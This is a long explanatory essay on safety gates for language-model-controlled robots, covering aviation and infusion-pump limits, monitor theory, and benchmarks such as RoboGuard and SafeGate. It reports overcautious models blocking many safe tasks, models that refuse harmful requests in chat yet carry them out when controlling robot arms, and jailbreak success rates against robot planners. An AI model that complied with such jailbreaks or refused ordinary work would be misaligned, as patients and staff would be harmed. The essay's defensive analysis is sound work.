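On September 14, 1993, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The aircraft's own logic had delayed the braking, according to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

An airliner slows on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust forward. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Deploying either in the air can be disastrous. In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed, and all 223 people on board died.

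The A320 therefore had a gate that released the reversers only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. It released the spoilers under the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes worked only if the wheels were turning fast enough, but they did not depend on the shock absorbers.

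Other pilots had reported sudden wind changes, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. They also had a strong tailwind, and they banked the aircraft slightly to the right to counter what they took to be a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters.

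The crew set the reverser levers to full about four seconds after the first contact. The nose gear and the right main gear were on the ground by then, but the logic blocked the reversers for another five seconds, while the aircraft covered more than 400 meters. The spoilers and reversers then started to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds after the left gear touched down. This was too late to stop on the wet runway, and the aircraft left the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 meters further on. A pilot and a passenger died.

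The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 meters more runway to stop. Releasing the reversers and spoilers when the crew asked for them might have prevented the crash or made it much milder, but it's impossible to be sure because the wings were still carrying part of the weight.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also found that the aircraft's design had affected the crew's actions by limiting their use of the brakes.

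No component of the gate had failed. Its rule was a reasonable test of whether the aircraft was on the ground, but it gave the wrong result when the aircraft landed fast on one side. PFHD does not count such wrongful refusals, in which a gate blocks a command that its designers would have wanted to allow.

### Who may override a refusal

The crew could not override the logic. The commission recommended that Airbus examine whether pilots could use spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the gate's conditions were not met.

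An override helps if the person has better information than the gate. At Warsaw, the crew's information was only partly better. They knew they needed to brake, but they wrongly believed that both main gears were firmly on the runway. Pilots with the same false impression a few feet higher could use an override to deploy the reversers in the air. The override would also have to work very fast, because the aircraft was using up more than 80 meters of runway every second.

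Better measurement can make an override less necessary. The aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read between 0 and 2 feet throughout the nine seconds. A rule that combined this reading with ground contact on one main gear might have released the spoilers earlier. But under that rule, a false reading of zero could remove part of the protection in flight.

The AI model must not be able to grant an override, just as it must not be able to reset the robot after a stop. It can request an override and give a reason, but a person should grant it with a physical control that the robot can't operate. The override should lift only one limit and expire after a short time. For example, lifting the arm's speed limit for ten seconds doesn't require disabling the light curtain.

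Some overrides give the machine no extra power. Many robot arms have a brake release that lets people move the joints by hand with the motors off. Releasing the brake could free the pinned pharmacist without letting the model move anything, but someone has to support a raised arm because it may drop. Similarly, a delivery robot that stops in front of a hospital bed is less dangerous if staff can push it aside.

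### Needless stops and disabled safeguards

If there is no acceptable override, people may make their own by taping over a sensor or leaving a key in the wrong position. Frequent needless stops make this more likely, and civil pilots disable terrain warnings for the same reason. With the humanoid monitor on its strict setting, only about 10 of the 386 alarms on the hypothetical day would be genuine.

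A strict monitor that people sometimes switch off may protect them less than a lenient one they leave on. The strict setting detects 99.4% of unsafe states and the lenient one 81.5%. If staff disabled the strict monitor a quarter of the time, it would detect only about 75% overall. It detects more than the lenient one only if staff leave it on at least 82% of the time.

The robot-arm maker Universal Robots says in *Preventive Measures* that a stop without a collision means the robot is working too close to its limits, and advises reducing the load on it, for instance by lowering the acceleration. Likewise, if an AI model keeps triggering the gate, the hospital can make the planner slower instead of loosening the limit. Universal Robots also warns against resetting stops automatically, which would remove the annoyance but also the chance that someone looks at the cause.

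This requires a record of every refusal, including the command, the limit that blocked it and what staff found when they checked. If most refusals come from one doorway or one kind of package, engineers can correct the rule for that case without weakening it elsewhere. The record should also include overrides, because daily overrides are a sign that the rule is wrong or that people have stopped taking it seriously.

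Correcting the rules takes weeks, but a patient may need the medicine in minutes. The gate can't distinguish vitamin tablets from adrenaline for someone whose heart has stopped, so it can't take into account the harm a refusal would cause. The hospital can prepare by marking urgent orders, alerting the ward as soon as the gate blocks one, and naming the person who then carries the package by hand.

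## What gets through when the intent upstream is misjudged?

The gate can't distinguish vitamin tablets from adrenaline, so it can't stop the robot from bringing the wrong one. The robot's speed, grip and route can be the same on both errands.

### Same inputs, same decision

A gate's decision depends on the command, the measured state of the machine and its surroundings, the stored rules and, in some designs, a record of past commands. If two situations match in all of these and differ only in something else, such as what the nurse meant, the gate must make the same decision in both. If the command is right in one situation and wrong in the other, that decision is a mistake in one of them, whatever the gate's rules are.

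Infusion pumps, which push fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate, are an exact example. "Smart" pumps compare the rate a nurse enters with limits stored for each drug. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested such limits for a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki. One drug was dopamine, which supports blood pressure. For a baby weighing 1 kilogram, the usual doses run from 2 to 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. At one of the unit's standard concentrations, these doses require pump rates of 0.12 to 0.6 milliliters per hour.

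Suppose the doctor orders the highest dose for one baby and the lowest for another of the same weight, and a nurse enters 0.6, the correct rate for the first baby, for both. The second baby receives five times the ordered dose. The pump receives the same drug, weight and rate for both babies, and 0.6 is below its limit of 0.99, so it starts both infusions without an alert. A limit low enough to stop the overdose would also stop the first baby's treatment.

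The designer of a gate can only choose which of the two mistakes it makes. Take a large group of matching situations in which a share p of the commands is wrong. If the gate passes them all, it is wrong in a share p of cases, and if it refuses them all, it is wrong in a share 1 − p. No rule can do better than the smaller of these. If H is the harm from passing a wrong command and R the harm from refusing a right one, refusing is better on average only when

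p × H > (1 − p) × R

If one delivery in 1,000 contains the wrong medicine, a gate that can't recognize it would have to block 999 correct deliveries to stop it. That makes sense only if a wrong delivery does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing a correct one. Most errands don't meet that threshold, so the gate should let the command through. A few might, such as carrying concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart. A hospital could forbid the arm to handle it and have people carry it instead.

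Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a broader argument about the concept of harm. Young treats what is really harmful as an uncertain quantity O and the system's written specification as another quantity, here called S, and argues that

I(O; S) < H(O)

Here, H(O) is the total uncertainty about what is harmful, and I(O; S) is the part that the specification removes. The strict inequality means that some uncertainty always remains, however much data the designers had. But mathematically, the two sides could be equal. The inequality is strict only if the specification doesn't fully determine what is harmful, which is most of what the argument is meant to establish. The example of the two babies supports a narrower point, but it doesn't need this assumption.

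### Kinds of miss

Wrong actions can get past the hospital robot's gate in several ways, and each depends on a different missing fact:

| Kind of miss | Example | What the gate lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | A nurse asks for Mr. Lee's antibiotics, and the model picks the package of another Mr. Lee | Which patient the nurse meant |
| Mistaken order, read correctly | A doctor confuses two drug names, and the robot brings the drug on the order | Which drug the doctor meant |
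| Action wrong only in context | The robot puts the package down among sterile instruments | That the table has to stay sterile |
| Permitted steps that are harmful together | The robot brings one patient a permitted dose of painkiller five times in a day | How much the patient has already taken |
| Needed action never taken | The robot leaves urgent medicine on the pharmacy desk | That a patient is waiting for it |

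A signed mission that names the right package lets the gate refuse the other Mr. Lee's package, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken order. Suppose a doctor treating a patient with dangerously high blood pressure wants hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, but orders hydroxyzine, which relieves itching and anxiety. The hospital's ordering system signs a mission for the hydroxyzine, the model reads it correctly, the barcode matches, and the robot delivers the package gently and on time. The patient gets the wrong drug even though every check passed.

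The signature can even stop the model from correcting the mistake. If the language model compares the order with the patient's diagnosis, infers that the doctor probably meant hydralazine and proposes that package, the gate rejects it because the mission names a different one. The gate should still reject it, since a model that could rewrite prescriptions would be a greater danger. But the model should be able to alert a pharmacist, who can have the order corrected and a new mission signed.

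Actions that are wrong only in context are hard to list in advance, since an instruction like "Put it on the table" is harmless in most rooms. Researchers have built benchmarks that place hazards in the way of ordinary tasks. *AuthGuard-R* describes SafeAgentBench, which tests whether a robot's language model can plan safely in interactive surroundings and whether it completes the task. Another benchmark, RoboJailBench, pairs harmless goals with hostile ones and reports both security and usefulness. If a benchmark measured only safety, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

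Designers can only test a model on hazards they have identified, so a model could handle every hazard in such a benchmark and still put a package among sterile instruments if nobody had thought of that case. The benchmarks also mostly test the model rather than the gate, and a gate that measures only speed and force would allow that action regardless of the model's score.

### Adding sensors

Adding a sensor to the gate helps if the sensor's reading differs between two situations that previously gave the gate the same inputs. For example, a radio tag could mark the table as sterile, and the gate could then block the arm from putting anything there. This only helps in cases that someone anticipated, because someone has to attach the tag.

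Even an accurate sensor can cause more needless refusals than useful ones when the errors it checks for are rare. Suppose 5 in 10,000 deliveries contain the wrong package. A label reader detects 99% of the wrong packages and mistakenly rejects 0.5% of the right ones. It stops nearly all 5 wrong deliveries but also stops about 50 right ones. At 200 deliveries a day, that is one needless refusal a day, which a hospital could probably accept if a person can quickly check the label. A reader that rejected 5% of the right packages would cause ten a day, and staff would soon want to bypass it.

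No sensor in the corridor can measure which drug the doctor meant. The hospital could collect evidence of the doctor's intent, such as the diagnosis, the patient's other prescriptions or a second doctor's opinion. Interpreting that evidence requires medical judgment, so the gate would become a much more complicated program with mistakes of its own.

### Remembering past commands

A monitor with a longer memory can catch steps that are acceptable separately but not in combination. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that may read files and send messages, but may not send anything after reading a file, because the message could leak the file's contents. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where it allows everything, and moves to a "file read" state when the program first reads a file. From then on, it halts the program at any attempt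 to send.

The hospital could use the same structure to control infection. The robot may enter an isolation room and the ward for patients with weak immune systems, but it may not go from the isolation room to the ward without disinfection. The gate only has to store one bit. Entering the isolation room sets the bit, disinfection clears it, and the gate blocks entry to the ward while the bit is set.

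A counter works for the painkiller. If each package contains 1 gram and the patient may take 4 grams a day, the gate can refuse the fifth package. The gate needs the patient's identity for each delivery and a record that survives a restart. If a crash resets the counter to zero at noon, the patient could receive 8 grams that day.

Such a rule protects against the combined harm only if it covers every route to that harm. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the rule has to include them all. In the hospital, a nurse could put a used tray from the isolation room on the robot while it waits in the corridor. The robot never entered the room, so the bit stays clear. Likewise, the painkiller counter misses tablets that nurses bring by hand.

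Harm can also be spread over several machines. Two delivery robots with separate gates can each bring the same patient 4 grams, and neither gate records more than the permitted amount. A shared record would solve this, but both gates would then depend on the network and the computer that keeps the record. If the connection failed, they would have to stop painkiller deliveries or risk exceeding the limit.

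Finally, engineers have to identify the dangerous combinations of actions. A robot with 50 permitted actions has 2,500 possible sequences of two actions and 125,000 sequences of three. Most are harmless, and engineers can group many of them, but they can't review every sequence by hand. Memory therefore works best for a few well-understood quantities that add up, such as doses, or for conditions that persist, such as contamination.

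### What halting a program can enforce

Schneider also worked out the general limits of such monitors. The analysis covers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. Such mechanisms include most operating system and hardware protections. The monitor may keep a record of everything the program has done so far, but it has no information about what the program will do next or might have done instead.

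Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. "The robot never goes to Station 103" is a safety property even if going there would hurt nobody. A rule that something good must eventually happen is a liveness property.

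The first condition excludes some rules about privacy. What a robot's route reveals about a patient's diagnosis depends on the routes it would have taken for other patients. A stop at the cancer pharmacy can reveal something if the robot goes there only for people with cancer, but reveals nothing if it stops there on every trip. A monitor that follows one trip can't tell these cases apart. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as requiring the same route on every trip, but the robot would then make many unnecessary detours. Blocking everything would enforce every rule of this kind, but would make the robot useless.

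Most of the limits in a robot's envelope meet the conditions. For example, an arm that has exceeded its speed limit can't undo that by slowing down, and the violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider sees no obstacle to using such monitors in safety-critical systems. However, the proof assumes that someone has written the right rule. A monitor can enforce "never deliver a medicine that the mission doesn't name", but that is a different rule from "never deliver a medicine that the patient doesn't need".

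### Why a gate can't make the robot act

Halting a robot doesn't help if the harm comes from inaction. Suppose a rule requires the robot to deliver medicine eventually. However long it stands in the corridor, it could still deliver later, so it never definitely breaks the rule and the monitor never intervenes. Even if the monitor did, stopping the robot would guarantee that it fails to deliver.

Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but the seller can still do nothing.

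Adding a deadline such as "deliver by 14:30" doesn't solve the problem. The deadline has a definite moment of failure and counts as a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the robot at 14:29 doesn't stop the clock. Schneider contrasts a limit in seconds with a limit in program steps, which a monitor can enforce because halting the program stops the count. A patient's illness also keeps progressing while the robot is halted.

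An attacker can exploit this weakness. *AuthGuard-R* notes that false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped. A gate designed to prevent dangerous movement doesn't block these stops, because each one is safe.

A more powerful monitor can do somewhat better. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert actions, or do both (edit automata). The robot gates that replace a command with a slower one, or with braking, do a simple form of editing.

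Their example of insertion is a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. When a passenger tries to board without having shown one, a monitor that can only halt must either let on someone who may never show a ticket or stop someone who may have been about to. A monitor that can insert actions makes the passenger show the ticket to the driver before boarding. Showing it again later does no harm, because showing it twice is equivalent to showing it once.

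A hospital gate could use this method to correct simple omissions. When the robot takes medicine out of a refrigerator with a motorized door, the gate could add a command to close the door. If the robot's own program sends the same command a moment later, the second command has no effect.

For most robot tasks, however, editing adds less than this example suggests. Ligatti and colleagues prove that the power to insert or suppress actions adds nothing if the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each acceptable action unchanged before it considers the next. Such a monitor can still enforce only safety properties. They observe that this requirement usually suits interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can continue. Robots are often in that position. A robot may need to grip a package and weigh it before it can plan the lift, so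 the gate can't hold back the grip until it has checked the rest of the task.

The gate can allow more if something else limits what the program can do. If engineers have shown that the robot's software always closes the refrigerator within ten seconds, the gate can allow the door to open, even though a door left open would be unacceptable.

To insert an action, the gate must also have the right action available and the information to choose it. Closing a door takes one fixed command, but to deliver a forgotten medicine the gate would have to identify the package, plan a route and avoid people. It would therefore need most of the abilities of the system it was supposed to check. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may also fail when a rule depends on a fact hidden from it. An edit automaton without access to the doctor's real intention has no reliable way to replace the wrong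 medicine with the right one.

### Narrower missions

A signed mission that names a single package leaves the robot no choice of package, but it shifts the risk to the person or system that writes the order. This is often worthwhile, because a hospital can have a pharmacist check orders before the robot moves. But the more closely the robot follows the order, the fewer chances there are for someone to notice that the order is wrong. A nurse fetching the medicine might have recognized that it didn't suit the patient.

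### Infusion pumps with dose limits

Smart infusion pumps are the best available field test of these arguments. They have a physical actuator, a gate with stored limits and a person who programs them, and hospitals have used them for decades. Some limits are "soft", so a clinician can confirm the dose and continue, while others are "hard" and can't be overridden (Blandford, Furniss and colleagues, 2016, *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*).

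Their study protocol cites an earlier survey at a large Chicago hospital that still used ordinary pumps. On one day in January 2003, teams of a nurse and a pharmacist compared 426 infusions with the patients' records. They found 389 errors, affecting 67% of the infusions. Most were problems like missing labels or identification bands, and few could have harmed the patient. The pump's rate differed from the order in 37 cases. Reviewers judged that stand-alone dose limits would have prevented only one of the 389 errors, a heparin infusion running at 2 milliliters per hour instead of 13. Heparin prevents clots, and too little could have been life-threatening.

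The other errors show why limits catch so few. Only three of the 37 wrong rates came from a mistake in programming the pump. One patient received four times the prescribed amount of dopamine because the pharmacy had supplied a bag four times as concentrated as the previous one. A pump that measures only flow can't detect a change in concentration. The estimate of one preventable error relies on the reviewers' judgment and on data from a single day at one hospital, so the true share could be several times higher and still be small.

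Schnock, Dykes and colleagues (2017), in *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, used a similar method at ten US hospitals that already had smart pumps. They checked 1,164 infusions for 478 patients and found at least one error in 699 infusions, or 60%. Only five errors were potentially harmful, about 0.4% of infusions. Franklin (2016), in *‘Smart’ intravenous pumps*, lists these as two wrong rates, one expired drug and two omissions, one of which was the most serious of the five. Dose limits can in principle catch a wrong rate, but not an expired drug or an infusion that nobody started.

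The fall from 67% to 60% doesn't measure the benefit of smart pumps, because the hospitals differed and both figures include breaches of paperwork rules, which vary between hospitals. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, a later British study, notes that published error rates range from 18% to 173% of doses (one dose can involve several errors). The ten-hospital survey also couldn't count the overdoses that the limits had blocked, because those infusions never ran.

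Kuitunen and colleagues tested the limits directly by programming pumps with deliberate errors for two imaginary babies. They set each limit 10% above the highest usual dose. All the limits were soft, since doctors in intensive care sometimes need to exceed the usual maximum. The results depended strongly on the kind of error:

| What the researchers entered | Test cases | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
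| The usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times the intended rate | 32 | 32 |
| Two or five times the intended rate | 64 | 38 |
| The rate meant for a different drug | 98 | 24 |

The limits caught every tenfold error, which a misplaced decimal point can cause. They missed about three-quarters of the mix-ups between drugs, because a rate meant for one drug is often plausible for another. These were constructed cases with a handful of drugs, so the percentages don't predict how often errors occur on a ward. Wrong rates accounted for only 21 of the 601 medication errors and near misses that the unit's staff had reported in two years.

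A wrong drug at a normal dose gets through for the same reason. The pump applies the limits for the drug the nurse selects from its list, and it can't detect that the bag contains a different one. The rate can also be normal when the nurse connects the right drug to the wrong patient. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* reports a widely accepted estimate that limits alone can avert only 28% of intravenous medication errors, since they can't detect a wrong patient, drug or time. The paper partly disputes that estimate and argues that clear drug names on the display can also prevent some wrong selections, though in those cases the nurse catches the mistake by reading the display, and the dose limit plays no part.

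### The overdoses that pumps did stop

The limits do block some very large doses. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 35,738 infusions at a hospital in Bogotá in 2023. Hard limits blocked 5,589 entries. For midazolam, a sedative, the limit was 15 milligrams per hour, and the highest blocked entry was 200. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, someone entered 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute, 350 times the limit of 0.8.

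Not every block prevented an overdose. The hospital recorded 735 blocks for midazolam but only 591 midazolam infusions, so staff must have hit the limit more than once during some of them. Other entries were just above the limit, such as 0.9 for noradrenaline, and the doctor may have wanted that dose. The study doesn't compare the blocked entries with the doctors' orders. Nurses might also have noticed some of the largest mistakes without the pump. The same caution applies to an often-cited result from another adult intensive care unit. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* reports that smart pumps there prevented 1,136 errors in two years, 74 of them among the most severe.

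In Bogotá, staff ran 34% of infusions without this protection, using a basic mode in which the pump doesn't identify the drug and so can't apply its limits. They also overrode soft limits 9,995 times. In the ten US hospitals, the share of infusions without dose checking ranged from 0% to 38%, according to Franklin. A robot's gate should be harder to bypass, but these figures suggest that if people can switch limits off, they may do so during a busy shift.

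Hospitals can also connect the pump to the patient's electronic record, which sends it the ordered drug and rate automatically. This is the pump's version of a narrower mission. A study by Skog and colleagues, which IVTeam's *smart iv pumps and dose error reduction* summarizes, found 16% fewer administration errors after hospitals made the connection. Of the recorded errors, 115 involved pumps that staff had programmed by hand and 34 involved pumps programmed automatically. These counts don't give the risk per infusion, which also depends on how often staff used each method.

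The wider evidence supports this but is weak. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five studies of connected pumps, which reported fewer errors of some kinds and fewer overrides of high-risk alerts. But all five compared hospitals before and after connecting the pumps, without a control group, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the effect. The connection also delivers mistaken orders to the pump more reliably, without correcting them.

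### Limiting the size and speed of a mistake

A gate can still limit how much harm a wrong goal causes, and how quickly. If nobody notices a wrong midazolam rate for half an hour, a patient could receive up to 7.5 milligrams under the 15-milligram limit, compared with 100 milligrams at the blocked rate of 200. In general,

largest amount delivered = highest permitted rate × time until someone stops it

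Halving either factor halves the worst case. A low rate also gives people more time to notice, so the two protections work well together. Young compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which responds to the current regardless of what the software was trying to do. For a robot, the limits would cover speed, force and reach.

The limit has to allow the largest dose that any patient might legitimately need, so it protects some patients better than others. In Helsinki, the dopamine limit was 16.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A baby with an order for 10 could receive up to 1.65 times the intended dose without an alert, while a baby with an order for 2 could receive up to 8.25 times the intended dose. Separate limits for groups of patients would narrow this range, as long as staff assigned each patient to the right group.

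Some harm hardly depends on the amount or the speed. A patient with a severe penicillin allergy can react to a normal dose, and vitamins don't help a patient who needs adrenaline, however slowly they are given. Feng and colleagues note that physical actions are typically irreversible, so a small mistake may also be permanent. In these cases, it matters where the robot's task ends. A patient may swallow the wrong medicine within a minute if the robot hands it over directly. If the robot delivers to a locked drawer at the nurse station instead, a nurse can still check the label against the patient's record before anyone takes the medicine.

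## Which checks belong in the model and which at the actuator?

Later checks catch more faults but have less information. For example, no sensor in the arm can supply the information a nurse has when comparing a label with the patient's record. A sensible rule is therefore to put each check as close to the actuator as it can go without losing the information it needs. A force limit can go in the motor drive, but a check on whether a bottle is safe for a confused patient has to run earlier because it needs the patient's record and some medical knowledge.

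### Checking a plan before the robot moves

The language model writes a plan for the robot's controller, such as "go to the pharmacy, pick up P1, go to Station 101". A program can check the whole plan before the robot moves. RoboGuard, presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025), does this in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model works out what general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", mean in the robot's current surroundings. It receives the rules and a map of rooms, objects and people, but not the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it. It writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about sequences of actions. If the map shows an emergency exit in region 14, for example, the model might write "never go to region 14".

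In the second stage, a conventional program translates the plan into the same notation and steps through it. If the plan satisfies the rules, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program replaces it with behavior that satisfies them. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the written rules whatever plan the robot's model proposed.

They tested RoboGuard on seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. With ten phrasings of each task and three kinds of surroundings, each attack had 210 trials:

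| How the attacker asked | Attacks that succeeded without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| With a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With a jailbreak written by a program | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With a jailbreak tuned against RoboGuard, using full access to its internal state | – | 5.2% |

In tests on a real wheeled robot, a program wrote jailbreaks for 35 harmful requests. The jailbreaks all succeeded without RoboGuard and all failed with it. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but only ten were tested.

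The failures came from the first stage. The second stage enforces whatever rules it receives, so an attack got through when the language model left a rule out, for instance when the rule depended on recognizing that a hammer can also be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The rules depend just as much on the map, since RoboGuard can't write a rule to protect a person who isn't on it.

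*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that starts checking earlier, with the request itself. A language model lists the request's hazards by examining the task, the surroundings and the person being served. For each, it considers physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers the robot would leave behind. Another step matches each hazard to a human-written template that specifies how to prevent it.

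Fixed rules then produce one of three decisions. SafeGate rejects a request if it poses a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers to a person if critical information is missing or no template fits. It authorizes everything else and attaches a contract to the task. For hot tea, a contract might require the cup to stay upright, allow the handover only if the patient is awake, and stop the robot if someone grabs its arm. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract and then monitors the robot as it moves. After a violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, so a robot holding hot tea would still need a separately approved way to end the task safely.

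The researchers compared five systems on a set of 230 tasks. They counted a task as blocked if the system rejected it or deferred to a person:

| System | Unsafe tasks accepted, of 100 | Safe tasks blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o with its own safety prompt | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its own safety prompt | 0 | 73 |
| SELP, an earlier plan checker | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

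RoboGuard did far worse here than in its designers' tests, mainly because the tasks differed. Those tests used openly harmful requests, while many of the dangers in the new set came from circumstances or missing information. Obi and colleagues also built both SafeGate and the new test, which probably favors SafeGate. Even a system with a perfect score on 100 unsafe tasks could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

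In 30 simulated household scenarios, all of them hazardous, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard authorized 28. A system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's result, because the test included no safe tasks. The researchers also describe results from a real robot but give no numbers.

SafeGate did worst on ambiguous requests. It should have asked a person about all of them, but it asked about only 28.3%. GPT-4o alone asked about 91.3%, but it also asked about nearly half of the safe tasks. SafeGate's low rate is a serious weakness for the hospital, where a nurse might say "take it to Mr. Lee" on a ward with two patients of that name.

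SafeGate's fixed rules also can't catch a hazard that the language model overlooks at the start, because SafeGate authorizes any request that triggers none of the other rules.

When a system does ask, a person's permission shouldn't replace the missing information. *LEASH* (2026) adds three gates to a robot agent. In its tests, the planner could stop to ask for clarification or permission, and the researchers always sent the same reply granting permission, which couldn't override a gate. Likewise, a nurse's "go ahead" shows that the nurse wants the delivery, but the system still can't tell from it what is in the bottle.

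### One language model checking another

RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the safety rules. Keeping the user's request from the rule writer protects it from manipulation but doesn't give it any knowledge the planner lacks. If GPT-4o doesn't associate a cleaning fluid with toxic fumes, the planner will propose using it in a closed room and the rule writer will write no rule against it.

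Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe plan once in 1,000 requests, and the checker misses 5% of unsafe plans in a benchmark. If their mistakes were unrelated, an unsafe plan would get through once in 20,000 requests. But if the checker misses half of this planner's unsafe plans, one gets through every 2,000 requests on average. Engineers should measure the checker on the planner's own mistakes. Using another developer's model as the checker may reduce the mistakes they share, but much of its training text is probably similar. Giving the checker a different source of evidence, such as a barcode, reduces shared mistakes more reliably.

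A separate safety check by a language model is still useful, because a model carrying out a task can miss a hazard that it would identify if asked. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested a model controlling a low-cost robot arm in 15 trials with hazardous requests, including one that involved chocolate and a cat. The model refused none of them. It completed the harmful action in 4 trials and failed in the other 11 because it handled objects clumsily. Of its 464 calls to the robot, 95% mentioned grasping and only 3 calls mentioned the harm. A separate safety check named the harm every time, even when given only the text.

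Newer, more capable models have a similar problem. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, unsafe tasks such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. It compared their refusals in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and concluded that refusals in text don't carry over to robot control. A developer who tests only a model's written answers can therefore overestimate its caution. A force limit wouldn't stop the arm from putting the can on the burner, since that takes little force.

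### Guardrails that predict outcomes

Checking each action separately can miss the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model to predict such moments and suggest a way out. Their method estimates

V = max over strategies ( min over time ℓ )

Here ℓ is the distance to failure, such as the gap between a car and an obstacle. For each strategy, the formula takes the smallest gap that would occur, and V is the largest of these gaps. If V is negative, no strategy can avoid failure, so the guardrail has to step in before V becomes negative.

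One of their examples is a shopping agent with seven items in its cart, a total of $469.89 and a budget of $50. It may remove at most five items before checkout. Without the guardrail, the agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a check on single steps would have passed them all. But the agent could then remove only two of the four items left, and the two cheapest cost $34.00 and $16.99, so it could no longer get the total below $50.99. The guardrail removed the expensive items and finished at $40.94.

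The guardrail stayed within budget on seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while the best of the smaller models did so on five. In a simulated driving task, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with exact information about the car and obstacles still failed in 13.2%, so many failures would have remained even with perfect perception.

The guardrail also overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions from which its recovery attempt would fail. A gate with this fault intervenes too late, as the delivery robot would if it used its dry-floor stopping distance on a wet floor. Training the guardrail also requires a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful. For now, such a guardrail could help a robot choose better plans, but a conventional stopping-distance check should still control the brakes.

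### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Google DeepMind assigns judgments about meaning to its robot models and leaves the physics to conventional subsystems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and, when needed, triggers low-level systems such as collision avoidance.

The developers test the model's judgment with a family of benchmarks named after Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original ASIMOV benchmark and tested "constitutions", which are safety rules in plain language that developers put in a model's prompt. Automatically amending one constitution raised agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the developers also trained their reasoning model on ASIMOV examples, some of which come from real injury reports.

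ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), covers injury risks, the limits of a particular robot body, and dangers that develop in a video. One task is to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarizes three weaknesses the benchmark revealed: models did worse with video than with text, no model reasoned adequately about the constraints of a specific body, and small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud.

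The last two weaknesses are good reasons to keep force and speed limits out of the model. The models that respond fastest have the poorest judgment, and a controller doesn't need to reason about the arm's limits if an engineer has stored them as numbers.

Prompt instructions can also be a clumsy way to limit force. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) added Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, to the prompts of models that controlled robots. This reduced harm but also made the robots worse at helpful tasks that require force. A robot that steadies a patient has to push back firmly, and a limit on measured force lets it do so up to a set threshold.

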